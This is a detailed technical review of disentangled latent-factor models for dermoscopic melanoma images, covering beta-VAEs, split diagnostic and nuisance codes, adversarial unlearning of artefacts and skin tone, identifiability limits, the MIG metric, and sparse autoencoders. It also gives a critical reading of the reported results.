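In a plain VAE, two factors can each record a mixture of hair and darkness. The usual remedy is the beta-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. With β = 5, the factor that added 3.8 to the loss now adds 19. The prior treats the factors as independent, so a larger penalty for departing from it discourages factors that vary together.

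It also discourages the model from recording anything at all. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term is the sum of three parts:

- the information that the code carries about which image it came from;
- the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), which is zero when the factors are independent across the dataset and grows as they become more dependent;
- the distance between each factor's overall distribution and the standard bell curve.

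Raising β penalises all three terms, including the information the decoder needs to rebuild the image. Later methods put the extra weight only on the total correlation, which measures how strongly the factors depend on one another. For example, if hair and darkness are each high or low with equal probability, their total correlation is 0 when they are unrelated and ln 2, about 0.69, when they are always high or low together.

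Independent factors aren't always what a doctor would want, though. If larger lesions in the training images tend to have more colours, a penalty on total correlation discourages the model from recording size and colour as separate factors. Independence also doesn't determine what the factors mean, because rotating two independent, normally distributed factors gives another independent pair that fits the images equally well.

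Gyawali, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Disentangled Representation Learning with the Beta Bernoulli Process*, tested different values of β on dSprites, a set of 737,280 synthetic images of simple shapes whose true factors (shape, size, rotation and position) are known. As they raised β, the latent factors became more independent, but the reconstructed images got worse. They scored disentanglement by the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the best-matching latent factor gives about a true factor than the second-best does. For a beta-VAE, the score rose from 0.19 at β = 1 to 0.48 at β = 5, then fell to 0.47 at β = 10. Past some point, a heavier penalty loses image detail without improving disentanglement.

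The detail lost in dermoscopy could be the pigment network, rather than the sharpness of a square's edge as in dSprites. *Learning Interpretable Disentangled Representations using Adversarial VAEs* tries to avoid this loss on skin lesions by combining a total-correlation penalty with adversarial training. Gyawali and colleagues changed the prior instead.

### A code in two parts

Gyawali and colleagues argue that the standard prior does two jobs at once. It asks for independent factors, which helps disentanglement, and it limits how complicated the code can be, which hurts reconstruction. They replaced it with a prior based on the Indian Buffet Process, named after diners who each choose some dishes from an endless buffet. Each factor k has an on/off switch bₖ and an amount aₖ, and its value is

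zₖ = bₖ · aₖ

The factors are still independent of one another, but each image can use a different selection of them. The chance that factor k is on is ν₁ν₂…νₖ, where each ν is a random number between 0 and 1 with average α / (α + 1). This chance shrinks as k grows, and α sets how many factors are on in a typical image. With α = 10, for example, the first factor is on in about 91% of images, the tenth in 39% and the fiftieth in under 1%. In theory there are infinitely many factors, but the program keeps only the first 50 for skin lesions.

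This prior covers only the nuisance part of the code. The encoder is an adapted version of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs. After AlexNet, the network splits into two branches. The nuisance branch learns without labels and produces the switched factors. The diagnostic branch learns from the melanoma label and outputs two scores, one for melanoma and one for benign. The decoder rebuilds the image from both parts of the code.

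The combined objective is to minimise

−L + ζ · [−log q(label | x)]

where L is the VAE objective with the new prior, the bracket is the ordinary classification loss (large when the model gives the correct diagnosis a low probability), and ζ sets the balance between them. For skin lesions ζ was 5. The published formula adds the classification loss to L rather than to −L, but training has to raise L and lower the classification loss, so the two need opposite signs.

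The readable factors are all on the nuisance side, contrary to what the phrase "diagnostic factors" suggests. The diagnostic side consists only of two class scores, with no separate variables for the pigment network, blue-white veil or streaks. A doctor can therefore find out only indirectly why the melanoma score is high.

Nothing in the loss keeps evidence of melanoma out of the nuisance branch either. The loss doesn't train that branch to predict the diagnosis, but it does train it to help rebuild the image, and a melanoma's irregular colours are part of the image. A researcher could check for this leak by training a new classifier on the nuisance factors alone. If it distinguished melanomas from nevi better than chance, the nuisance factors would still contain diagnostic information. Gyawali and colleagues do not report such a test on the skin images.

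### Two more correct answers

They trained and tested on the ISIC 2016 data, holding back a fifth of the 900 training images for tuning. They compared the model with AlexNet alone and with a version that has the same split latent code but a standard Gaussian prior. The test set has 379 images, 75 of them melanomas, so a program that called every lesion benign would be right on 304. The counts and intervals below are calculated from the published percentages and AUCs.

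| Model | Correct out of 379 | Accuracy | AUC | Approximate 95% interval for the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lesion called benign | 304 | 80.21% | 0.50 | none |
| Split code, standard prior | 310 | 81.79% | 0.73 | 0.66–0.80 |
| AlexNet | 313 | 82.59% | 0.75 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Split code, Indian Buffet prior | 315 | 83.11% | 0.79 | 0.73–0.85 |

The new model classified two more images correctly than AlexNet and 11 more than the all-benign rule. The second margin means that its correctly flagged melanomas outnumbered its false alarms by 11, but accuracy alone doesn't determine either count. The model might have caught 15 melanomas with 4 false alarms or 45 with 34, and it would be a very different tool in each case.

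Gyawali and colleagues report that the gain in accuracy is significant (p < 0.04, paired t-test). A test that paired the two models' answers image by image could not give that result. Even if the models disagreed on only those two images, p would be about 0.16, and any further disagreement would raise it. The researchers may instead have compared repeated training runs, which would show that the gain holds across random starts but not that it would hold for new patients.

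The AUC is the better evidence, because a rise from 0.75 to 0.79 would be useful. The intervals in the table come from Hanley and McNeil's approximation, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.033 to 0.035. Both models scored the same images, so part of that error is shared. If the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.5, the gap of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.034. The gap would reach conventional significance only if the correlation were above roughly 0.8. More melanomas would narrow the intervals. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) resampled a test set of 342 images, half of them melanomas, and got an interval of 0.88 to 0.94 around an AUC of 0.913, about half as wide as the intervals in the table.

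The result could therefore reflect a real improvement or none. AlexNet was also a weak baseline by 2019, so even a real improvement over it would not show that separating the factors helps a strong classifier. Comparing the two split-code models is more informative about the method, because they differ mainly in the prior. With the standard prior, the split code did slightly worse than AlexNet, and its average squared error in rebuilding the images was 1,521, compared with 1,097 for the new prior. Splitting the code did not help by itself, and any benefit depended on a nuisance part rich enough to describe the images.

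### Swapping the label and moving the factors

To find out what the diagnostic part had learned, Gyawali and colleagues combined a test image's nuisance factors with the opposite diagnosis, had the decoder rebuild the lesion, and compared the two versions of the image. When they switched a melanoma's label to benign, the differences fell mainly on areas of asymmetric colour or atypical network inside the lesion. Dermatologists look for the same signs, which is encouraging.

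The evidence is three example images, and the paper does not report how often the changes fell on recognised signs across the test set. The method also shows what the decoder associates with the label, which could include a shortcut. If many melanomas in the training images had a ruler beside them, switching a label to melanoma might add a ruler to the image.

The researchers examined the nuisance factors by latent traversal, moving one factor at a time from −5 to 5. One factor changed the lesion's size and another changed its position. Fewer than three in a thousand draws from a standard normal distribution fall beyond ±3, so the images at the ends of the range come from values far outside the decoder's usual inputs. The researchers also found a switch that controls local colour in the lesion. Varied colour is one of the ABCDE criteria and is visible in most dermoscopic signs, yet this switch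 belongs to the nuisance part of the code. Diagnostic information may have leaked into that part, which the loss allows.

Gyawali and colleagues describe size and location as generally irrelevant to melanoma, but the D in ABCDE stands for a diameter above 6 mm. In *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019), by contrast, researchers trained another type of disentangling VAE on ISIC lesions and picked out ten factors they thought relevant to diagnosis, covering size, roundness, darkness and border definition.

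Apparent lesion size can reasonably be treated as either diagnostic or a nuisance, because a lesion's size in the photograph isn't its size on the skin. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, point out that no common guideline keeps sizes comparable between ISIC images. Gyawali and colleagues also cropped the centre of each photograph and resized it. Apparent size therefore mixes the lesion's diameter with the magnification and the cropping, and a model can't separate these without a scale. Treating it as a nuisance discards a clinical criterion along with the effects of the camera's settings, but treating it as diagnostic could give the model a shortcut if clinics photograph worrying lesions closer up. The camera system behind ISIC's 2024 images avoids this problem by measuring lesion size directly.

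### Showing the doctor similar cases

Listone and Murano use the latent factors differently, without naming them. Their program finds earlier lesions whose factors are close to those of the new one and shows the doctor those lesions with their diagnoses.

They took the melanomas and nevi from the ISIC 2019 data, with 17,297 images for training and 3,822 for testing. Their VAE has two additions. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell real photographs from rebuilt ones, pushes the decoder towards sharper images. A small classifier attached to the 256 means pushes melanomas and nevi apart in the code. The training loss is

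reconstruction error + KL + 50 × classification loss + 150 × discriminator loss

with the weight on the KL term rising from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. After training, they passed the 256 means to XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, and it produced the melanoma score.

This model doesn't separate diagnostic from nuisance factors in the sense Gyawali and colleagues use. The label shapes the whole latent code, and the loss puts no extra weight on making the latent factors independent. Listone and Murano list the beta-VAE, which adds that weight, as future work.

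Listone and Murano's model reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.906 for ResNet50, a widely used classifier that they trained on the same images. With more than 1,300 melanomas in the test set, the gap is about four times its standard error, so it is not noise. The model's accuracy was 81.3%, against 84.8% for ResNet50, or 133 more errors in 3,822 test images. It beat one of the modern networks, ConvNeXt-T, but this means very little because ConvNeXt-T's accuracy of 65.28% is exactly what a program would score by calling every lesion a nevus.

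The paper presents the loss of accuracy as a deliberate trade for interpretability, so the quality of the retrieved cases is the important question. It reports how often a lesion's nearest neighbours had the same diagnosis. The table compares these results with the average expected from a random draw from the training images, 26% of which are melanomas.

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Random draw |
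|---|---|---|
| Share of five cases with the lesion's diagnosis, all lesions | 72.0% | 57% |
| The same, for melanomas only | 44.7% | 26% |
| At least one of five cases has the lesion's diagnosis | 93.9% | 92% |
| At least one of ten cases has the lesion's diagnosis | 97.1% | 98% |

The last two rows do not count in the system's favour, because nevi are so common in the archive that almost any handful of cases includes one. With ten cases, a random draw does slightly better than the nearest neighbours. But a melanoma's five nearest cases include 2.2 melanomas on average, while the overall results imply about 0.7 for a nevus. A panel with several melanomas is therefore some evidence that the lesion is a melanoma.

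A score of 49.5% gives a doctor little to work with. In Listone and Murano's example, the system shows her two nevi and one melanoma beside a lesion with that score. She can judge for herself whether they really resemble the lesion, and ignore a case that seems similar only because of the lighting.

On average, 2.8 of the five cases shown beside a real melanoma are nevi. A doctor who counts the diagnoses instead of studying the pictures would often be wrongly reassured. For about 230 test lesions, none of the five retrieved cases had the same diagnosis as the lesion. If nearly all of these lesions were melanomas, about one in six melanomas was shown with five nevi. Listone and Murano describe the retrieved cases as confirmed by biopsy, but ISIC accepted expert agreement or follow-up for many of the benign lesions in the 2019 data.

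Their figures also cover all the test lesions, although they recommend the search for borderline ones, whose neighbours are presumably more mixed. They did not test the search with doctors. They also did not try it with ResNet50's internal features, which would have shown whether a hospital could retrieve similar cases without the loss of accuracy.

### Removing a nuisance that someone has labelled

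When researchers already know which nuisance worries them, they can attack it directly. Adversarial unlearning needs a label for the nuisance on every training image, such as "hair" or "no hair", and uses a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers. One classification head predicts the diagnosis from those numbers, and a second head predicts the nuisance. Training then works as a contest:

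- the nuisance head minimises its own error, L_nuisance;
- the diagnosis head minimises L_diagnosis;
- the feature extractor minimises L_diagnosis − λ · L_nuisance.

Because of the minus sign, the extractor changes its features to make the nuisance head worse at its task. Programmers implement this by reversing the sign of the correction that the head sends back. The number λ sets how much diagnostic accuracy the extractor may give up to remove nuisance information. If training succeeds, the features no longer show whether there was hair in the picture, so the diagnosis can't depend on it. But the nuisance head can also fail because it is too simple, so a better check is whether a new classifier trained on the finished features can detect the nuisance factor.

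Unlearning hair gave a small gain. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Dermoscopic Image Feature Representation Learning for Melanoma Classification*, labelled hair and similar lines on every image in the ISIC 2020 training set. Unlearning these raised the AUC from 0.922 to 0.929 in five-fold cross-validation (training five times and holding out a different fifth of the images each time). The gain was smaller than the standard deviation between folds, which was 0.008 to 0.009. Digitally erasing the hair first did not help. Three erasing methods gave AUCs of 0.909, 0.921 and 0.921, possibly because erasing leaves traces or damages the image of the lesion underneath.

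A better test compares photographs of the same lesion with and without the artefact. *Skin Deep Unlearning* used 130 lesions from Heidelberg, 23 of them malignant, each photographed with and without surgical pen marks. To test rulers, it pasted them onto the unmarked photographs. Before training, it exaggerated the shortcuts in the ISIC data by removing benign lesions that had the artefact and duplicating melanomas that had it. It compared Learning Not to Learn, which relies on the reversed correction, with Turning a Blind Eye, which trains the features until the nuisance head's predictions are spread evenly over the options, and with a hybrid of the two. The results are AUCs.

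| Training | No pen marks | Pen marks | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

For each artefact, the best unlearning method recovered well over half of the lost performance and barely reduced performance on clean images. The artefacts still hurt performance somewhat after unlearning, and the best method for pen marks was the worst of the three for rulers. With only 23 malignant lesions, some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

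The same researchers tried to make the model unlearn differences between cameras, using image dimensions as a proxy for the camera. With their preferred network, the unlearning method Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 on ordinary clinical photographs and from 0.853 to 0.908 on a benchmark of 100 dermoscopic images. It made no difference on another dermoscopic set, and with ResNet-101 it lowered the AUC on all five test sets. The researchers chose their preferred network for its results on those same test sets, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

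### Separating disease from skin colour

Skin tone is the most consequential nuisance factor, because a classifier that relies on it will treat patients unequally. Most ISIC images have no skin tone labels, so *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) estimated them with an algorithm and trained a classifier to unlearn them. It reports a 14.8% improvement over the baseline on one outside set of clinical photographs, even though the estimated labels were often wrong.

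Automatic labels of this kind are hard to trust. Attia and Mukherjee tried a common measure that estimates skin tone from the colour of the skin around the lesion. They stopped using it after finding that shadows, hair or the lesion itself had darkened many of the images it labelled dark. They also compared unlearning with a simpler remedy, in which a program finds the lesion and repaints the skin around it in a random tone before training. On lesions with swapped backgrounds, the unlearning model, which they had trained to ignore the brightness of the image border, scored 73.4%, no better than the 74.5% that an ordinary classifier averaged. The model trained on repainted images scored 81.0%. Random backgrounds that did not resemble skin worked just as well, so the benefit came from breaking the link between background and diagnosis.

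The improvement hardly carried over to real patients with dark skin. On 100 such images from ISIC, repainting raised accuracy from 64% to 66%, a gain of two images. A classifier with no correction, trained on the full dataset instead of a smaller balanced subset, scored 82%. Repainting may have helped so little because it changes the skin around a lesion but leaves the lesion looking as it did on light skin.

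In *DFCA*, Zhao and Ding (2025) run each image through two encoders, one for disease and one for skin tone, and penalise overlap between their outputs. A contrastive loss pulls together the disease features of images that share a diagnosis, whatever the patient's skin tone, and pushes apart those with different diagnoses. The same kind of loss groups the skin-tone features by skin tone, whatever the diagnosis. Zhao and Ding kept the overlap penalty small because a lesion's colour depends on both the disease and the skin. After training, they discard the skin-tone encoder and diagnose from the disease features.

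On Fitzpatrick-17k, a set of 16,577 clinical photographs labelled with six skin tones, Zhao and Ding's model reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.8% to 86.3% for six other methods. Without the separation step, its accuracy fell to 85.5%. Accuracy was lowest in the second-lightest group, at 85.9%, and highest in the second-darkest, at 91.3%. The model ranked last of the seven on one published fairness measure, which compares accuracy between skin tones, but its published score of 89.9 doesn't match the accuracies in the same table. Dividing the lowest accuracy by the highest gives 94.1, and the same calculation reproduces the published scores of several of the other methods. The result is indirect evidence about melanoma on ISIC, because the task was to sort many skin conditions into three broad groups and the images were not dermoscopic.

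All of these methods treat skin tone as a label. Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images*, argue that a single label can't describe the colour of skin in a photograph, which also depends on the light, the camera and blood flow. Their model rebuilds each image from a colourless version and a heavily compressed colour code. Because the code can hold so little, it mostly keeps colour information that applies to the whole image. Only a few of its 256 entries were active, and changing the code along certain paths reproduced the effect of a camera's white balance or of warmer skin.

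This is perhaps the clearest example of readable nuisance factors in skin images, and the model found them without labels. But separating out colour can easily destroy evidence. Without a correction step, changing the overall colour washed out scars and ink marks, and it could do the same to a bluish veil over a melanoma, which is also a local patch of colour. Diagnosis improved only slightly. Classifiers trained on images recoloured to match the target patients reached 77.2% accuracy at telling malignant from benign lesions (standard deviation 1.4 points over repeated runs), against 76.1% (1.8 points) for an earlier method of altering the training images.

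### What debiasing leaves behind

Bissoto and colleagues ran the harshest test of unlearning. They labelled seven artefacts by hand (dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches) and built "trap" sets in which the artefacts go with one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing, so a classifier that relies on them will fail. An ordinary ResNet18 scored an AUC of 0.447, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After unlearning all seven artefacts, it scored 0.514, and a much larger network with unlearning reached 0.545. On an outside set of dermoscopic images, unlearning raised the smaller network's AUC from 0.722 to 0.760, but Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the methods were "not ready" for skin lesions.

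*Skin Deep Unlearning* objects that they removed seven artefacts at once without testing each one separately, so a single faulty head could have spoiled the result. Its own experiments partly support this objection, because unlearning the instrument alone worked better overall than unlearning it together with pen marks or rulers. However, this finding is of little help in building a real system, since real images contain all of these artefacts together.

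Patient characteristics are harder still to separate because they are partly legitimate diagnostic evidence. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained classifiers on ISIC images with controlled sex and age distributions. Adversarial training narrowed or closed the performance gap between the sexes when the training data were balanced or mostly female, but did little when the data were mostly male. Classifiers performed best on the youngest patients regardless of the distribution. Age affects melanoma risk, so removing all information about age from the features probably removes some diagnostic information too.

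A model penalised for relying on a nuisance factor can still rely on its absence. Many benign lesions in ISIC have a coloured patch beside them. *What is Missing?* (2026) recreated this bias artificially and penalised the classifier for treating a patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The classifier could still treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy, and the usual maps of which pixels mattered did not reveal this. Penalising both uses fixed the problem, but the researchers knew what to penalise because they had added the patches themselves.

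Known artefacts may not be the main problem. Bissoto and colleagues found that each of the seven artefacts they studied was only weakly related to malignancy in the ISIC images. Many weak clues could add up to a strong one, but the researchers thought the problem more likely came from subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. Unlearning can't remove those because nobody can label them.

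## Checking whether a learned factor means one thing

An auditor can rely on a factor named "hair" only if it tracks hair and nothing else. A total-correlation penalty encourages factors to be independent of each other, but an independent factor can still mix hair with something else, and an auditor can't detect the mixture from unlabelled images.

### Two descriptions of the same images

Suppose that the lesions in a set of images differ only in darkness, d, and hair, h, and that these are independent standard normal variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

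u = (d + h) / √2

v = (d − h) / √2

u and v each have a variance of 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of d and h, which is 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v are independent standard normal variables, like d and h. A decoder can recover d = (u + v) / √2 and h = (u − v) / √2 and draw exactly the same images. A model that learned u and v would therefore fit the photographs as well as one that learned d and h. But raising u by 1 raises both darkness and hair by about 0.71, so neither name fits u.

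Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors z₁, …, zₙ with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). Normal variables are the easiest case. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back.

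A method that uses only images can't determine whether z or f(z) produced them. If its learned factors match those in z, they mix the factors in f(z), and vice versa. More images don't help, because both produce the same distribution of images.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may still be possible in practice. A network's design or loss may make it more likely to learn d and h than u and v, and real images may have a structure that suits this built-in tendency, called an inductive bias. Someone still has to check that the learned factors are ones a dermatologist would recognise.

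### What makes the answer unique

In the two-factor example, only the angle of rotation is unknown, so a little extra information is enough to find it. This could be a few images labelled for hair, or one lesion photographed before and after shaving. Only h differs between those two photographs, so u and v change by equal and opposite amounts, which reveals the hair direction. The Heidelberg photographs with and without pen marks could reveal the ink direction in the same way.

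Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, recommend settings of this kind, with a few explicit labels or with weaker supervision such as knowing which images belong together. The underlying theory concerns when a model is identifiable, meaning that only one answer fits the data. Independence is enough to separate factors that combine linearly and aren't normally distributed, but the causes of a photograph don't combine linearly, and in that case independence alone is not enough.

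Knowing which clinic each image came from can also help. Suppose darkness has a variance of 1 at both clinics, while hair has a variance of 1 at clinic A and 4 at clinic B. At clinic B the covariance of u and v is (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent there. A model whose factors must be independent within each clinic therefore cannot use u and v. This works only if darkness and hair are independent at each clinic, and if both clinics' cameras turn them into pixels in the same way, which is doubtful for ISIC images. Even then, the theory does not determine the factors' names or scales.

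### What 12,000 trained models showed

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the usual methods find the right factors anyway. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six kinds of VAE with a disentanglement penalty, six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points (seeds) and seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known. They scored each model with six measures of disentanglement.

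The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. Because of the seed, runs with a bad setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

The researchers also could not identify, without labels, the runs that happened to disentangle well. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings tuned on one labelled dataset and then used on another did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance. When the measure of disentanglement also changed, the figure was 54.9%.

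The penalties made the randomly drawn codes less correlated. But for most methods the encoder's means, which people usually read as the factors, became more correlated as the penalty grew. A published total correlation near zero may therefore describe only the drawn codes, while the means are still correlated.

Locatello and colleagues found that models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer labels. They measured this by dividing the classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Researchers often hope that disentangled factors will reduce the number of labels needed, which would be valuable in medicine.

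They urge caution about that result because few of their models were well disentangled, the only task was to recover the true factors, and they did not test interpretability or fairness. In the 2020 commentary, they cite later studies that found disentanglement useful for fairness, abstract visual reasoning and robotics data. None of this evidence comes from skin images, whose true factors are not fully known.

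### The mutual information gap

Gyawali and colleagues scored their models on synthetic shapes by the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more information the best-matching latent factor carries about a true factor than the second-best does. Researchers divide this gap by the entropy of the true factor, the most information a latent factor could carry about it, to get a score from 0 to 1, and then average the scores over all the true factors.

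Suppose hair is present in half the images, so its entropy is 1 bit. One latent factor, read as high or low, agrees with the hair label in 90% of images and gives 0.53 bits of information about it. Another agrees in 70% and gives 0.12 bits. The gap for hair is 0.41. If two latent factors each agreed in 90% of images, the gap would be 0, because the model would have spread information about hair over both. The rotated variables u and v also score 0, since both give the same amount of information about hair.

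A high MIG does not guarantee that a latent factor means one thing. Suppose one latent factor takes four values, for pale and hairless, pale and hairy, dark and hairless, and dark and hairy. Its value determines both hair and darkness, so if the other factors carry no information about either, the MIG is 1. Modularity checks whether each latent factor depends on at most one true factor. In the experiments of Locatello and colleagues, it was the only measure that did not correlate with the others.

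### An 81.6% improvement on ISIC images

*Learning Interpretable Disentangled Representations using Adversarial VAEs* (Sarhan, Eslami and colleagues, 2019) applied the MIG to the ISIC 2018 images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its VAE had 32 latent factors, a total-correlation penalty, a discriminator, and residual blocks, which make deep networks easier to train. The paper calculated one MIG for the seven diagnoses and another for the lesion's elongation, orientation and size, measured from about 2,000 outlined lesions.

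The researchers trained a small classifier on the latent factors of 10% of the images and tested its accuracy on the other 90%. Of the 10,015 images, 6,705 show nevi, so calling every lesion a nevus would be right 66.95% of the time.

| Model | MIG, diagnoses | MIG, shape | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lesion called a nevus | none | none | 66.95% |
| Plain VAE | 5.23% | 2.74% | 67.88% |
| VAE with total-correlation penalty | 6.92% | 3.53% | 68.61% |
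| Sarhan and colleagues' model | 12.57% | 9.24% | 70.02% |

The gap rose from 6.92% to 12.57% of the available information, which Sarhan and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 81.6%. Most of the rise came from the residual blocks, since the gap reached 11.61% with them and without the discriminator. The new model's accuracy was 1.4 points above the older method's and 3.1 points above the rule that ignores the image.

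A good model may also score poorly on the diagnosis MIG, because dermatologists recognise melanoma by several signs. A model with separate factors for the pigment network, the blue-whitish veil and streaks would spread the evidence for melanoma over all of them, so the gap would be small. The shape MIG is a fairer test of whether factors are separate, though size is perhaps the only thing it covers that a dermatologist would call a sign of melanoma.

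Sarhan and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs, so chance could account for some of the differences, given that the random seed had a large effect in Locatello and colleagues' experiments. Sarhan and colleagues also show traversals for three lesions, which they judged themselves. In their model, changing the skin colour barely alters the lesion's size and elongation, while in the plain VAE all of these change together.

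### Four checks on a trained model

A researcher can run the following checks on any latent-factor model, in this order.

In a blind traversal test, researchers can choose perhaps 50 lesions at random, to avoid picking flattering examples. For each one, they generate a strip of images per factor by moving that factor from −2 to 2, which covers about 95% of the prior's probability. Dermatologists who don't know the factor's name look at each strip and choose what changed from a list that includes "nothing" and "several things". Some strips should follow random directions in the latent code instead, as a control.

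A factor fails if the dermatologists see two things change together, as they would with u, or if they see hair change on one lesion and colour on the next. The method fails if they agree as often about the random strips as about the real ones. A factor that passes may still mean more than one thing, because the encoder may record things that the decoder doesn't draw.

**Diagnosis from the nuisance factors alone.** This test checks for leaks by trying to predict the diagnosis from only the nuisance factors. Gyawali and colleagues did not report it on their skin images. It needs new patients and a classifier flexible enough to find curved relationships, because a linear one can miss leaks. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the nuisance factors contain diagnostic information. Suppose melanomas are on average 2 units darker than nevi, hair is unrelated to the diagnosis, and both darkness (d) and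 hair (h) have a standard deviation of 1 within each diagnosis. Darkness alone then gives an AUC of 0.92, and a factor labeled "hair" that is actually (d − h) / √2 gives 0.84.

If the nuisance factors predict melanoma with a high AUC, information about the lesion may have leaked into them, or hair may be correlated with melanoma in this dataset, which is a shortcut. Hiding the lesion and rerunning the encoder helps to distinguish these causes, because the AUC stays high only if the signal comes from outside the lesion. It is also worth testing whether the diagnostic factors predict labels for hair, ink or rulers.

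To check stability across seeds, we can train the model ten times from different random starts and match each factor to its closest counterpart in every other run, ignoring the sign. A stable factor has a correlation near 1 with its counterparts. If one run learned d and h and another learned u and v, the best match for "hair" would have a correlation of only 0.71. An unstable factor may also appear in only three of the ten runs or split into two. The 2020 commentary mentions a method that uses stability to choose among models without labels. Stability doesn't prove that a factor's name is right. If larger lesions in the archive tend to be darker, every run may find the same mixture of size and darkness.

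Another check is to repeat the earlier ones, without retraining the model, on images from a clinic that supplied no training images. The hair factor should still separate hairy from hairless images. In a failure, its AUC might drop from 0.95 to 0.65, or the darkness factor might shift by a whole unit for every lesion because the new camera exposes differently. It is best to compare nevi with nevi, because clinics also differ in their mix of diagnoses. The medical students' labels for hair and pen marks on the 2019 images make part of this check possible with ISIC data.

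### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work on finding factors starts from a large image model that somebody has already trained. Such a model turns a picture into a list of perhaps a thousand or two thousand numbers, called an embedding, and each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding x as a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero for any one image:

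z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vz

W, b and V are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zₖ|

so the features must rebuild the embedding while the penalty keeps few of them switched on. A VAE might describe a lesion with 32 factors that are always in use. A sparse autoencoder might have 16,000 features and use a few dozen.

Sparsity is an inductive bias, and the two-factor example shows when it helps. A hairy lesion of average darkness has d = 0 and h = 1, so the absolute values sum to 1. In the rotated version they are 0.71 and 0.71, which sum to 1.41, so the penalty is lower when hair and darkness have separate factors. A lesion that is both dark and hairy has d = 1 and h = 1, which sum to 2, while the rotated version has a sum of only 1.41, all from u. If hair and darkness usually occur together, the penalty is therefore lower for the mixed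 factors.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list this merging among the known failures. A feature can also split into several narrower ones, or miss cases that more specialised features pick up. The researchers compared the features with human labels on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Groups of up to three features matched a label better than any single feature did, but much less well than a classifier trained on the labels.

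Klotz and colleagues also edited images to change one attribute at a time, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and checked whether the matching features responded. Larger dictionaries of features often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. Three commonly used scores did not reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and one of them rated the untrained ones higher.

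Tests of learned factors in medicine have mostly used images other than dermoscopy. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) trained 16,384 features on a mammogram model and compared the ten most active for each finding with regions marked in the dataset. On a scale where 1 means perfect localisation, the best feature for a breast mass scored 0.316, and three of the ten scored 0. One feature that was active whether or not there was calcification highlighted the background. In Nakka's example pictures, features for calcification seemed to fit the marked regions better than features for masses, but the measurements mostly showed the opposite, which is a good reason not to judge factors from a few chosen pictures.

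*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI slices. With one image model, ten features recovered 87.8% of the full embedding's AUC on anatomical tasks, about 0.80 compared with 0.907. That percentage overstates the result because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The ten features kept roughly 73% of the embedding's advantage over guessing.

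In their more informative control, sparse autoencoders were trained on an image model with random weights. In some settings they rebuilt its embeddings nearly as well as autoencoders trained on a trained model did, but their features gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that features mean anything. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, and a separate run of the same model picked the right description out of five for 70% to 83% of features. No radiologist judged the descriptions, and the scans showed only normal anatomy.

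Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) used dermoscopy images in *DermFM-Zero*. They built a large skin-image model, trained a sparse autoencoder on its embeddings, and kept the features that helped separate melanomas from nevi in 827 images from Derm7pt. A program then used the model's text encoder to match each feature with a term from a fixed medical vocabulary, which became the feature's name. A feature can get a name this way even if no term fits it well.

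A pigment network appeared in 94% of the 50 images that the new model ranked highest for it, and the figure for streaks was 64%. CLIP, a general model not trained specifically on skin, scored 52% and 22%. For dots and globules, CLIP scored 84% and the new model 94%, so that sign is probably common in the dataset and easy to find by chance. These figures also don't measure how many lesions with streaks the feature missed.

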